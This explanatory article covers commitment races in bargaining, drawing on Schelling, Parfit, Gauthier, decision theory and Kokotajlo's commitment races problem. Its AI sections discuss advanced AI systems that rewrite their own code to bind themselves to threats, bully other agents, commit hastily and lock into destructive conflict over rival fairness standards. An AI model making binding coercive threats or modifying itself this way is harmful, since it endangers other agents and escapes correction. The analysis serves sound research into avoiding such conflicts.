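# Commitment races in bargaining: why agents bind themselves to threats and how updateless agents resist them

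## What are commitments, threats and updateless agents?

A commitment is a choice about future actions that an agent cannot later revise, even if it wants to. Commitments matter in bargaining because a side that can no longer give way often gets the better deal. For example, if two drivers are heading toward each other and one visibly tears out the steering wheel, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has a strong reason to swerve.

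A commitment device is any means of making a binding commitment that others can see, such as a contract, a machine or published source code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also count model weights, company bylaws and governmental constitutions. The device has no effect if others can't see it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will end the world in response to a nuclear attack, but it deters nobody because the Soviets delay announcing it for a few days. Some commitments are conditional, meaning that their content depends on what others do or commit to. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that cooperates if and only if it can verify that its counterpart will cooperate.

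When more than one side has a commitment device, each may gain by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. Researchers call this a commitment race, and commitments made without this knowledge can turn out to be incompatible. Much of the debate concerns updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best from their prior beliefs, whatever they have learned since. Such agents may be able to resist other agents' commitments without a commitment device of their own.

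The subject arose in work on AI because software may be able to bind its own later actions and show others the code that binds it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or weights. People, by contrast, rarely meet an exact copy of themselves or an infallible predictor of what they will do.

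### Three games

Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other, each of whom can yield or dare. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Dare | 5, 1 | −5, −5 |

A player's best response is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In Chicken, a driver should yield if the other will dare, since 1 is better than −5, and dare if the other will yield, since 5 is better than 3. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain by daring instead. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and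 in both of them one player dares while the other yields.

The drivers can also randomise. If each dares with probability 1/4, yielding brings an average of 3 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 2.5 and daring brings 5 × 3/4 − 5 × 1/4 = 2.5, so neither has a reason to change. They crash one time in sixteen, and each averages less than the 3 each would get if both yielded. The payoffs don't determine who should give way, but a visible commitment to dare does, provided that only one driver makes one.

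In the Ultimatum game, two players have 10 units to divide. A proposer names a split, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The payoffs when the players make no deal, here (0, 0), are called the disagreement point. Suppose the players can only split the 10 into whole units. A responder offered 1 does best to accept, because 1 is more than 0, and a proposer who foresees this can offer 1 and keep 9.

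But suppose the responder has announced a policy of turning down anything below 5. A proposer who believes the announcement does best to offer 5. The result is an equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing alone. Yet if the proposer did offer 3, the responder would lose 3 units by keeping its word. An announced action is credible when the other side believes it because the agent would in fact carry it out. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter notion, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires best responses at every point of a game, including points that play never reaches. The even split is not subgame perfect, because it depends on a refusal that the responder would not carry out.

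In the last game, a target holds 10 units, and a threatener demands 6 of them. If the threatener carries out the threat, it loses 1 unit and the target loses 8.

| What happens | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 10 |
| Threat, and the target pays | 6 | 4 |
| Threat, refusal, and the threatener carries it out | −1 | 2 |
| Threat, refusal, and the threatener backs down | 0 | 10 |

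A target who is sure the punishment will follow pays, because paying leaves it with 4 and refusing leaves it with 2. A target who is sure the threat is a bluff refuses and keeps 10. If the target assigns probability q to the punishment, refusing is worth 10 − 8q on average, so paying is better when q exceeds 3/4.

If the target refuses, the threatener gets −1 by punishing and 0 by backing down, so its best response is to back down, and a target who has worked this out never pays. A commitment device changes this by removing the option of backing down. The disagreement point then moves from (0, 10) to (−1, 2), so paying 4 units looks better to the target than refusing. Carrying out the threat would still destroy 9 units in total, and the threatener profits only if the target gives in.

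### Threats and warnings

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished threats from warnings in 1984. Both take the form "I shall do X unless you do Y". The statement is a warning if doing X would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both. A landlord who says he will let the flat to a higher bidder unless the tenant pays more rent is giving a warning. The demand for 6 units is a threat, because carrying out the punishment would leave the threatener worse off too.

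The distinction matters for credibility because a listener has good reason to believe the speaker will do X if the speaker would gain from it. A threat needs further support, such as a commitment device or a known disposition to follow through, because the speaker would rather not carry it out when the time comes.

Parfit identifies threats by their payoffs, regardless of who is in the right. If the responder in the Ultimatum game vows to reject an offer of 3, carrying out the vow costs the responder 3 and the proposer 7. That is worse for both, so the vow is a threat in Parfit's sense, though most people would call it holding out for a fair share. Parfit allowed for this, noting that some threats are defensive. But to tell extortion from a refusal to be cheated, an agent that resolves never to give in to threats also needs a standard for what each side could properly expect in the first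 place. Bargainers often disagree about what that standard should be.

### Choosing acts and choosing policies

Whether the target pays in the threat game depends on how it makes decisions. Causal decision theory, or CDT, is the rule of choosing, at each moment, the act whose causal effects are best given what one then knows. In the notation of MacDermott and colleagues the agent picks the act d with the highest value of

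E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs].

Here E[U] is expected utility, D is the agent's decision and Obs is what the agent has observed. The "do" marks an intervention, which means the agent evaluates the act as though someone had set it from outside. The act then has its usual effects but carries no information about what came before it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, called CDT the academic standard and found the same reasoning in statistics, economics and game theory. The best responses worked out for the three games use this reasoning too, since the player holds the other side's conduct fixed and does as well as possible against it.

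Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, described a case that puts pressure on this rule. A predictor who is honest and never wrong tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent is of the kind that would have paid on heads. (Nesov's own version swaps the sides of the coin and has a prize of $10,000.) Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth

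½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

If the coin lands heads, the agent knows that it can't get the $1,000 and that paying would only make it $100 poorer, so a causal decision theorist refuses. The same agent would gladly have bound itself to pay if offered the chance before the toss. Nesov ruled this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

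Evidential decision theory, or EDT, treats an act as evidence and picks the one that indicates the best expected outcome. This drops the "do" from the formula, leaving E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]. Newcomb's problem shows how EDT differs from causal decision theory. An opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing, and a transparent box holds $1,000. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because that choice is evidence that the million is inside. The expected sum is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents are already settled and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

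EDT mostly does no better than CDT against threats, because an evidential decision theorist also updates. When it learns something, it revises its beliefs and then judges every act by the revised beliefs alone. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, EDT recommends the same choice as CDT, as MacDermott and colleagues observe, because an agent that can see the money learns nothing more about it by choosing. In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent has already seen the coin land heads, so paying tells it only that it loses $100. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* therefore lists both theories as refusing to pay. Similarly, once a binding threat has arrived in the threat game, the target expects 4 from paying and 2 from refusing under either theory, so it pays.

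EDT has a weakness of its own here. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent with a 0.4 percent chance of losing $150 million in a company scandal. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The researcher explains this rule in the message. On reading it, an evidential decision theorist reasons that paying would mean no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean a scandal and a loss of $150 million. So it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. CDT recommends refusing. An agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average, because it receives the message 99.6 percent of the time, while one that refuses loses an average of $0.6 million.

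Those averages compare policies. A policy is a plan for what to do in every situation the agent might meet, or, as Soares and Fallenstein define it, a mapping from observations to actions. An updateless agent ranks policies by its prior, the beliefs it held before receiving the information in question, and then does what the best policy prescribes for its actual situation. The formula now intervenes on the rule that produces the act, rather than on the act itself, and no longer conditions on the observations. On heads in Counterfactual Mugging, the updateless agent hands over its $100 without any device compelling it to, because paying on heads was part of the plan worth $450.

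Despite the name, an updateless agent still responds to what it sees. Its policy may well be to carry an umbrella only when it rains. Soares and Fallenstein note that acting on one's observations is usually the best policy. The two ways of choosing lead to different actions in cases like Nesov's, where what someone else does depends on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. Threats often have this structure, since a threatener has to guess how the target would respond before deciding whether to threaten.

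Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to Wei Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory, and further back to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for deciding by policy. The second component of Dai's theory matters when agents resemble each other. Because identical programs give identical outputs, an agent should reason as if its choice also determined what its exact copies do.

Not everyone accepts that an agent should pay on heads. Parfit argued in 1984 that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition but irrational to act on it. On his view, the agent that pays has a profitable disposition but is irrational to give up the $100.

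Updateless agents face a further difficulty because their choices depend on their prior. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined an opposite predictor, "No-mega", who rewards agents that would have refused to pay. Suppose No-mega also gives $1,000, and the agent expects to meet it with probability p and Nesov's predictor with probability 1 − p. Paying is then worth $450 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $1,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below 9/29, about 31 percent. An updateless agent that began with p at one half would refuse to pay Nesov's predictor even when certain which of the two it had met.

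## Why would a causal decision theorist bind itself to a threat?

A causal decision theorist gains nothing in the threat game by only stating a threat. If both sides are causal decision theorists who know each other's payoffs, the target can tell that the threatener would back down after a refusal, so it refuses. The threatener can predict this, so it expects a payoff of 0 whether or not it makes the threat.

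Now give the threatener one earlier move. Before it speaks, it can switch on a machine that will punish any refusal, in full view of the target. The target now does better to pay, so the threatener ends up with 6. Looking ahead from the first move, the threatener therefore compares

E[U | do(bind)] = 6 with E[U | do(don't bind)] = 0,

and switches the machine on. It would give up anything less than 6 units for the chance to do so.

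Switching on the machine is an ordinary causal choice, because the target will see that it is on and pay as a result. Punishing the target would leave the threatener 1 unit worse off, but the threatener leaves that loss out of its calculation because it expects never to have to punish.

A less confident threatener has to count the 1 unit it would lose by punishing. If it thinks the target will pay with probability p, binding is worth 6p − (1 − p) = 7p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 1/7. So a causal decision theorist would bind itself even against a target it expected to refuse four times out of five. On average it would gain 0.4 units and the target would lose 7.6. If the threatener would lose 12 units by punishing instead of 1, it would need p to be above 2/3.

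### Schelling on tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this logic in the 1950s. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he put it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later reprinted the essay as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

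His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer can't convincingly claim that $16,000 is his limit. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. His limit is now really $16,000, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets his price.

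Schelling pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. If the third party accepts, the bet is void and the bargaining starts again. The bet therefore works only if the third party is hard to reach or has its own reasons never to renegotiate.

Similarly, a threatener who would rather not carry out a threat still has an incentive to bind himself to it, "because the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who was last able to prevent an accident. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves the last chance to the other driver, just as the machine in the threat game leaves it to the target.

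Most of the devices Schelling described are more ordinary than a punishing machine. Union leaders can stir up their members until the members would throw them out for accepting less than $2, and then truthfully tell management that they can't settle for $1.60. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Even apparent madness can help, since a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

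A commitment also has to remain binding after the threat has failed. Once the target in the threat game has refused, both sides prefer the outcome without punishment, (0, 10), to the one with it, (−1, 2). If anyone can release the threatener then, both sides have a reason to ask for the release, and a target who foresees this will not take the threat seriously. Schelling concluded that a threat should leave as little room as possible for judgment when the time comes to carry it out. He also thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments, since most of the available methods are ambiguous or unreliable.

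The target can use similar tactics. It can do the forbidden thing before the threat arrives, arrange for others to share the loss, make itself impossible to reach, or appear too obstinate to heed a threat. But it must act before the threatener commits. As Schelling put it, being out of town doesn't help once the messenger arrives with a threat that already binds its sender.

### Bullies and cowards

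Kokotajlo (2019), in the LessWrong post *The Commitment Races problem*, calls consequentialists both "bullies" and "cowards". They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who they think might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, however those incentives came about. Both behaviours come from looking only at what will happen next. An agent that does this binds itself when it is the threatener, since 6 is more than 0, and gives in when it is the target, since 4 is more than 2.

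Kokotajlo uses "consequentialist" in a narrow sense, for agents that choose by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's earlier malice produced the options they now face. A causal decision theorist is a consequentialist of this kind if its goals concern only future benefits. The word is broader in ethics, where consequentialism is the view that outcomes alone determine which acts are right, and an outcome can include facts about the past. Someone who thinks it bad in itself for an extortionist to profit could refuse to pay and still be a consequentialist in the ethical sense. A causal decision theorist that also valued not rewarding extortion would have different payoffs, and might refuse.

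Kokotajlo notes that even a consequentialist won't hand its lunch money to a bully if doing so invites more bullying later. He thinks this concern for reputation deters most everyday threats, but not those where the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little.

Kokotajlo also considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so they might be rare among advanced AI systems too. One of his replies is that people have few commitment devices, as Schelling had noticed. A person can't make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI system might only have to alter its code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks the reader to imagine how badly this could have gone if she had been able to bind herself. Still, he wrote that he was not certain the problem was a big one.

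### Parfit's island

A machine removes the later choice, but an agent might also bind itself by changing its character. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked whether it would then be rational to act on the new character. He imagined people who are transparent (they can't deceive one another) and never self-denying (they never do what they believe will be worse for them). Anyone in this world would gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, and announcing the change, because everyone would believe him. He would still avoid making a threat that he expected to leave him worse off, since he would act against his own interests only to fulfill a threat he had already made.

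Some threat-fulfillers might use threats only in self-defence. Others could demand the largest share of any joint project, or force people into slavery by threatening mutual destruction. Parfit's answer to them is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who disregards threats even when he knows this will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller would not threaten a transparent threat-ignorer, because he would have to carry out the threat and would gain nothing from making it.

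Parfit tested this with a case he called My Slavery. You and I share a desert island, and you have become a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that could destroy it. By threatening to set off the bomb, you force me to work for you. Killing you wouldn't help me, because the bomb goes off unless you regularly dial a secret number. The only limit on your power is that my life must remain worth living, since otherwise I would lose nothing by refusing. Similarly, the threatener in the threat game can't extract more than the 8 units its punishment would destroy.

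But if I could make myself a threat-ignorer and you could see the change, you would gain nothing from further threats, so my slavery would almost certainly end. There is a small risk that you will threaten me anyway, but the likely benefit far outweighs it. Parfit concludes that it is rational for me to make the change. If I can't do so without believing that ignoring threats is always rational, he thinks it is rational to make myself believe that too.

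In the sequel, How I End My Slavery, we both have bad luck. You forget for a moment that I have changed, and threaten to blow us up unless I give you a coconut. I know you will do it, but I refuse, and we both die.

Parfit denied that this refusal is rational. The agent acts on a belief that it was rational to acquire, so in one sense it is not irrational, and Parfit called it "rationally irrational". But the refusal is disastrous for the agent and better for no one. Parfit therefore concluded that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to acquire the disposition to do it and the belief that doing it is rational.

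Parfit's argument also implies that punishing is irrational for a threatener that has changed its character to become a threat-fulfiller. The change may be worth 6 units to the threatener, but if the target refuses anyway, the threatener loses 1 unit by punishing and gains nothing.

### Gauthier, Kavka and deterrence

Parfit was arguing against the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition it is in one's interests to have. Gauthier was mainly concerned with promises. He claimed that it is rational for people to keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit them more, because people whom others can trust get into agreements that benefit everyone. The same reasoning seems to apply to threats.

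Nuclear deterrence made the question urgent. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka described a defender who intends to retaliate if a wrongdoer commits an unjust offence. The intention may prevent the offence, but if the offence happened anyway, for instance because the wrongdoer turned out to be insane, retaliating could well be wrong. So it might be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Kavka compared these moral paradoxes with the strategic ones Schelling had found, in which a deterrer gains from being irrational, having fewer options or knowing less. There is a similar puzzle about rationality, because a state might protect itself by intending to retaliate, even though retaliation would be pointless and suicidal once the missiles had been launched.

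In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) distinguished two views. Kavka and David Lewis treated whether a threat is justified and whether carrying it out is justified as logically independent questions. Gauthier and Dworkin thought that if a threat is legitimate, which for Gauthier meant rational, carrying it out needs no separate justification. Lewis replied in *Devil's Bargains* that it may be "rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior".

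In the threat game, suppose the threatener believes that a sincere intention to punish will make the target pay nine times out of ten. Adopting the intention is then worth 7 × 0.9 − 1 = 5.3 units on average, and everyone in the debate can agree that adopting it is worthwhile. They disagree about what the threatener should do if the target refuses. On Gauthier's 1984 view, the threatener should punish, because the value of its policy depended on its willingness to do so. Lewis and Parfit would call the punishment irrational, since the threatener would lose 1 unit and could no longer influence the target.

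Gauthier argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit (2001) answered in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that the policy requires only the intention to retaliate, and that retaliation itself is an unwelcome side effect of the policy's failure. This seems right for a single threat. If others are watching and will face threats of their own, retaliating may still have a purpose, but then its ordinary causal effects are enough to justify it, without a special theory.

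Parfit also pressed Gauthier on the island case. Gauthier at first accepted that refusing the coconut was rational. He later said that acting on a disposition was rational only while one still had reason to believe that acquiring it had made one's life go better. Parfit then supposed that being a threat-ignorer had once saved his life, and that a rescue party had just landed on the beach. On the revised view, it would still be rational for him to refuse the coconut and die minutes before being freed, because the past benefit outweighed the present loss. Gauthier could avoid this by asking whether the disposition is in one's interests at the time of acting. But then it would be rational to break a promise whenever one could do so secretly and profitably, which his theory was meant to rule out.

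In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier still held that it can be rational to carry out a costly assurance, such as a promise to cooperate in return for help, but he no longer defended carrying out a threat that had failed.

Gauthier's argument that holds up best against Parfit's objections is that if we believed retaliation to be irrational, we would be unable to form the intention to retaliate. Kavka's Toxin Puzzle raises the same difficulty. Someone offers a large prize for merely intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, and will pay before the time comes to drink it. The prize is a good reason to form the intention, but it gives no reason to drink, and it isn't clear that a person can intend something they know they will have no reason to do. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejected two arguments that drinking becomes rational because intending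 to drink is.

If Levy is right, a clear-headed causal decision theorist may be unable to bind itself by resolve alone. It would then need something that works without its later agreement, such as Schelling's contract, Parfit's changed character or a rewritten program. An agent with such a device doesn't need to settle the philosophical dispute, because it will follow through whether or not doing so is rational.

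### What a self-modifying CDT agent turns into

An agent that can rewrite its own program could adopt many commitments at once. Kokotajlo thought that consequentialists have strong incentives to make themselves updateless as soon as possible. But a causal decision theorist values a rewrite only for its effects, so it has no reason to make a commitment that won't change anyone's behaviour.

An agent facing Counterfactual Mugging might learn of the game before the coin lands. If the predictor has not yet examined the agent's program, the agent can rewrite itself to pay on heads. The predictor will see the new program, so the rewrite secures the full $450 that a policy of paying is worth on average. But if the predictor made its forecast from a copy of the old program taken the day before, the rewrite cannot affect the prize. It would only add a half chance of losing $100, an average loss of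 $50, so the agent leaves its program alone.

The resulting agent, usually nicknamed "son-of-CDT", acts differently depending on when others examined it. Suppose it rewrites itself on Monday and later meets Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examined it on Tuesday, it takes only the opaque box, because on Monday it had reason to ensure that the predictor would find a one-boxer. If the predictor examined it on Sunday, it takes both boxes, as any causal decision theorist would. An agent that was updateless from the start would take only the opaque box in both cases.

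Threats follow the same rule. A CDT threatener binds itself if the target will see the commitment and can still respond, and gains nothing by doing so if the target has already made an irrevocable decision to refuse. A CDT target that expects a threatener to inspect it can rewrite itself to refuse, and so keep 10 units instead of 4. Once a bound threatener has made its demand, the same rewrite would leave the target with 2 instead of 4. (An updateless target may not need a rewrite at all.)

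People still disagree about whether this means CDT gets outcompeted. Some defenders of updateless theories argue that it does, because a CDT agent either turns itself into a different kind of agent or ends up with fewer resources than agents that follow good policies. They see little point in calling the first outcome a success for CDT, since the best choice by CDT's own standards is then to stop following it.

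The opposing argument is that a causal decision theorist who commits because of the effects of committing is still following causal decision theory. On this view, competition favours agents whose visible character leads others to treat them well, not agents whose sacrifices would have helped them only if someone had been able to observe those sacrifices in time. An agent that is asked to pay after the coin lands heads in a one-off Counterfactual Mugging, with no earlier chance to commit, just loses $100 by paying. It likewise just loses by making a modest demand that the other side won't see before fixing its own.

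Part of this dispute is about the label, since both sides can agree on what the rewritten agent would do. The rest is a factual question about how often predictors rely on information from before an agent could rewrite itself. When they do, an agent built from the start to pay would collect Nesov's prize half the time, while son-of-CDT never would. Few people need to worry about this, because nobody had a detailed model of them before they first thought about commitments. But a developer or rival may well keep an old copy of an AI system's weights, and a later rewrite can't change a prediction already made from that copy.

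## What happens when both sides can commit?

In the threat game, only one side had a commitment device. Now suppose both drivers in Chicken have one. Each can either tear out the steering wheel, which commits that driver to dare, or wait to see what the other does and respond. If one commits and the other waits, the waiting driver sees that the first can no longer swerve and yields, so the committed driver gets 5 and the waiting driver gets 1. If both commit, they crash and get −5 each. If both wait, assume for now that they trust each other enough to yield, and each gets 3.

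These payoffs are the same as in Chicken, with "commit" replacing "dare" and "wait" replacing "yield". A commitment device settles the game if only one driver has it, but if both do, they play the same game earlier, when deciding whether to commit.

Suppose a driver thinks the other will wait with probability y. Committing is then worth 5y − 5(1 − y) = 10y − 5 on average, and waiting is worth 3y + (1 − y) = 2y + 1, so committing is better when y is above 3/4. The mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers randomize, also carries over. Both drivers then remove their wheels 1 time in 16, and each averages 2.5 instead of the 3 they would get if both waited. If the drivers can't trust each other to yield after waiting, and would randomize at that point, waiting is worth less, and committing is better when y is above 12/17, or about 71 percent.

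This gets worse if the drivers can tear out their wheels at any point during the approach and each immediately sees what the other has done. Whoever commits first gets 5 and the other gets 1, so being first is worth 4 units. If one driver plans to commit ten seconds before the cars meet, the other does better to commit at eleven seconds, and so on back to the earliest moment they can commit. At that moment neither driver has seen the other act, so they are back in the game where both may commit simultaneously.

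A driver who joins the race also ignores most of the harm, which falls on the other driver. If the other driver has an 80 percent chance of waiting, committing raises a driver's own average payoff by 0.4 units, from 2.6 to 3, and lowers the other driver's by 3.6, from 3.4 to −0.2.

### Why it can be bad to know what the other side has done

Free information can't hurt someone who is deciding alone, since they can ignore it, but it can hurt you in a commitment race because the other side's actions depend on what you will know. In a game of chicken, seeing that the other driver has torn out their steering wheel lets you avoid a crash by yielding, but they tore it out only because they expected you to see it and yield.

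The order that matters here is the order in which the agents reason about each other, which researchers call logical time, rather than the order on the clock. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes agents that learn about each other, each on its own subjective timeline, and give in to whatever commitments they have learned about so far.

Suppose program A reads program B's source code on Monday and works out that on Friday B will demand 9 of 10 units and accept nothing less, whatever A does. If A has made no commitment of its own and always chooses its best response, it will accept 1 unit. B makes its demand four days after A predicts it, but B is first in logical time, because A worked out B's demand before choosing its own and B's demand didn't depend on A.

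This can reward agents for thinking less. A crude program that demands 9 units from everyone comes early in logical time. A sophisticated one that models its opponents before deciding anything comes late, and gets only 1 unit against the crude one if it responds to what it finds in the usual way. Its skill at prediction is what puts it at a disadvantage. (An updateless agent need not respond in the usual way, though such agents may end up racing each other.)

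Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit is greatest in what he calls acausal bargaining, where agents never exchange messages and each acts on its predictions of the others. An agent can't bluff about being committed, because the others are in effect observing its thoughts. It has to actually commit, and if it keeps thinking first, it may learn something that makes it give in.

### Committing before thinking

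Agents that commit early do so without knowing what others have done, and they may have thought little about game theory, who else exists, or which demands others will find reasonable. An obvious objection is that an advanced AI system would foresee a disastrous commitment and make a better one. Kokotajlo replies that the system will weigh the value of further thought against the value of influencing others, and that the value of influencing others will push it to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. Even a system that eventually becomes wiser than people might be less wise than they are when it commits.

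He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passes, which lets the pot grow. Both do well if both keep passing. But a player who expects the other to take the pot next turn does better to take it now, and in the standard version the same reasoning applies to every turn back to the first. Similarly, agents in a commitment race would gain as a group from learning more before they commit, but each gains from committing early.

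Repeated dealings don't reliably solve the commitment race problem. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone, because each can punish departures from it. Many divisions of the gains are therefore stable, including very unequal ones. Kokotajlo infers that an agent that commits first may still get to choose among them.

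Besides the ease with which AI systems can alter their own code, Kokotajlo gives four reasons they might fare worse than people. They can more easily make others believe their commitments, particularly when others can predict their behavior. Some may be hard to retaliate against, which removes a deterrent to making threats. Reputation may restrain them less, partly because their threats could do more damage and partly because they may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. Finally, people themselves make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them, and Kokotajlo wants AI systems to do so less often.

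Someone might also hope that a system gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other silly arguments for acting before it's too late, and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo would welcome this but doesn't think anyone should count on it. The derivation from Chicken gives his caution some support, since the argument for committing isn't silly for a driver who is 80 percent sure the other will wait.

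The same derivation shows a weakness in Kokotajlo's argument, which gives agents a reason to race only if they expect most others to give way. An agent that expects to meet many stubborn opponents should hold back, because an aggressive commitment would mostly lead to crashes. He shows that the incentive exists for agents that expect to meet "cowards", but doesn't estimate how common such agents will be.

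### When two ideas of fairness collide

A race can end badly even if neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think for a while about bargaining and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet many years later, each judges the other to be a bully, and their commitments lock them into war.

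The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both well-known proposals for a fair division. The Nash solution is the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have obtained.

Suppose that the two systems are dividing 10 units of computing time and get nothing without a deal. The second system can use at most 5 units. If u₁ and u₂ are their payoffs, the possible deals satisfy

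u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10 and u₂ ≤ 5.

The product u₁ × u₂ is largest at (5, 5), so this is the Nash solution. The first system could get at most 10 and the second at most 5. Giving each two-thirds of its maximum uses all 10 units, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (6.67, 3.33).

The first system does better under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and the second under Nash. If each has committed to the standard that favours it, the first insists on 6.67 and the second on 5. These demands total 11.67, which is 1.67 more than the 10 units available, so they can't reach a deal and they lose all 10. Any damage from the punishments they have promised would add to that loss. If each had adopted the standard that favours the other, their demands would have totalled 8.33, and they could have agreed.

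Choosing a standard in advance is itself a game of Chicken. The first system can always get 5 by settling for the Nash solution, so insisting on 6.67 gets it more on average only if the second will settle for 3.33 with probability above 3/4. The second system can always get 3.33, so it should insist on 5 only if the first will settle for 5 with probability above 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, the first system insists with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/4, so they clash in 1 of 12 cases. On average, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3.33, which is what each would get under the standard it likes less.

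Kokotajlo's systems are in a worse position because they chose their standards without knowing which opponent or set of deals they would face, so neither could weigh the chance of a clash. He doesn't claim that war is the default outcome, only that the stakes justify much more thought about how to prevent it.

### What economists have proved

Schelling argued informally that bargaining may end in deadlock if both sides try to bind themselves. Vincent Crawford modeled this formally in 1982. As Dutta (2010) describes the model, two bargainers choose at the same time whether to attempt a commitment, and an attempt succeeds if the bargainer turns out to be unable to back down. Crawford assumed that only each side itself knows what it would lose by backing down, so neither knows how firmly the other is bound.

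Rational bargainers can fail to agree in this model. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that when large penalties for backing down are unlikely, disagreement can occur in every equilibrium. One explanation is that each side is tempted to make an aggressive demand because the other can probably back down with little loss. Occasionally, both sides turn out to be unable to back down without a large penalty. If each side is in this position 10 percent of the time, independently, both are in 1 case in 100.

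Whether commitment is wasteful depends partly on private information. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that the outcome is efficient in models where both sides know the costs of backing down and chance doesn't affect whether a commitment holds. Commitment then typically changes who gets what without reducing the total.

In a model that Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published in 2008, attempts to commit can fail by chance. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the model's main lesson is that if bargainers can attempt commitments only before they negotiate, and can't be sure the attempts will succeed, both may be unable to avoid aggressive and incompatible commitments. Each attempt has a small cost c. Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly eliminated any strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does.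 If attempts never fail, three outcomes survive. One side takes everything in the first, the other side takes everything in the second, and conflict is very likely in the third. If attempts succeed with probability q below 1, only one outcome survives, and conflict occurs in it with probability q².

A simplified version shows where the q² comes from. Two sides must divide 10 units, and each can either wait or try to commit to taking nearly all of them. If neither side ends up bound, they split the units evenly. If only one does, the other gives in. If both do, both get nothing. The table gives one side's average payoff for q = 0.9, ignoring the small cost.

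| | Other side waits | Other side tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 0.5 |
| Try to commit | 9.5 | 0.95 |

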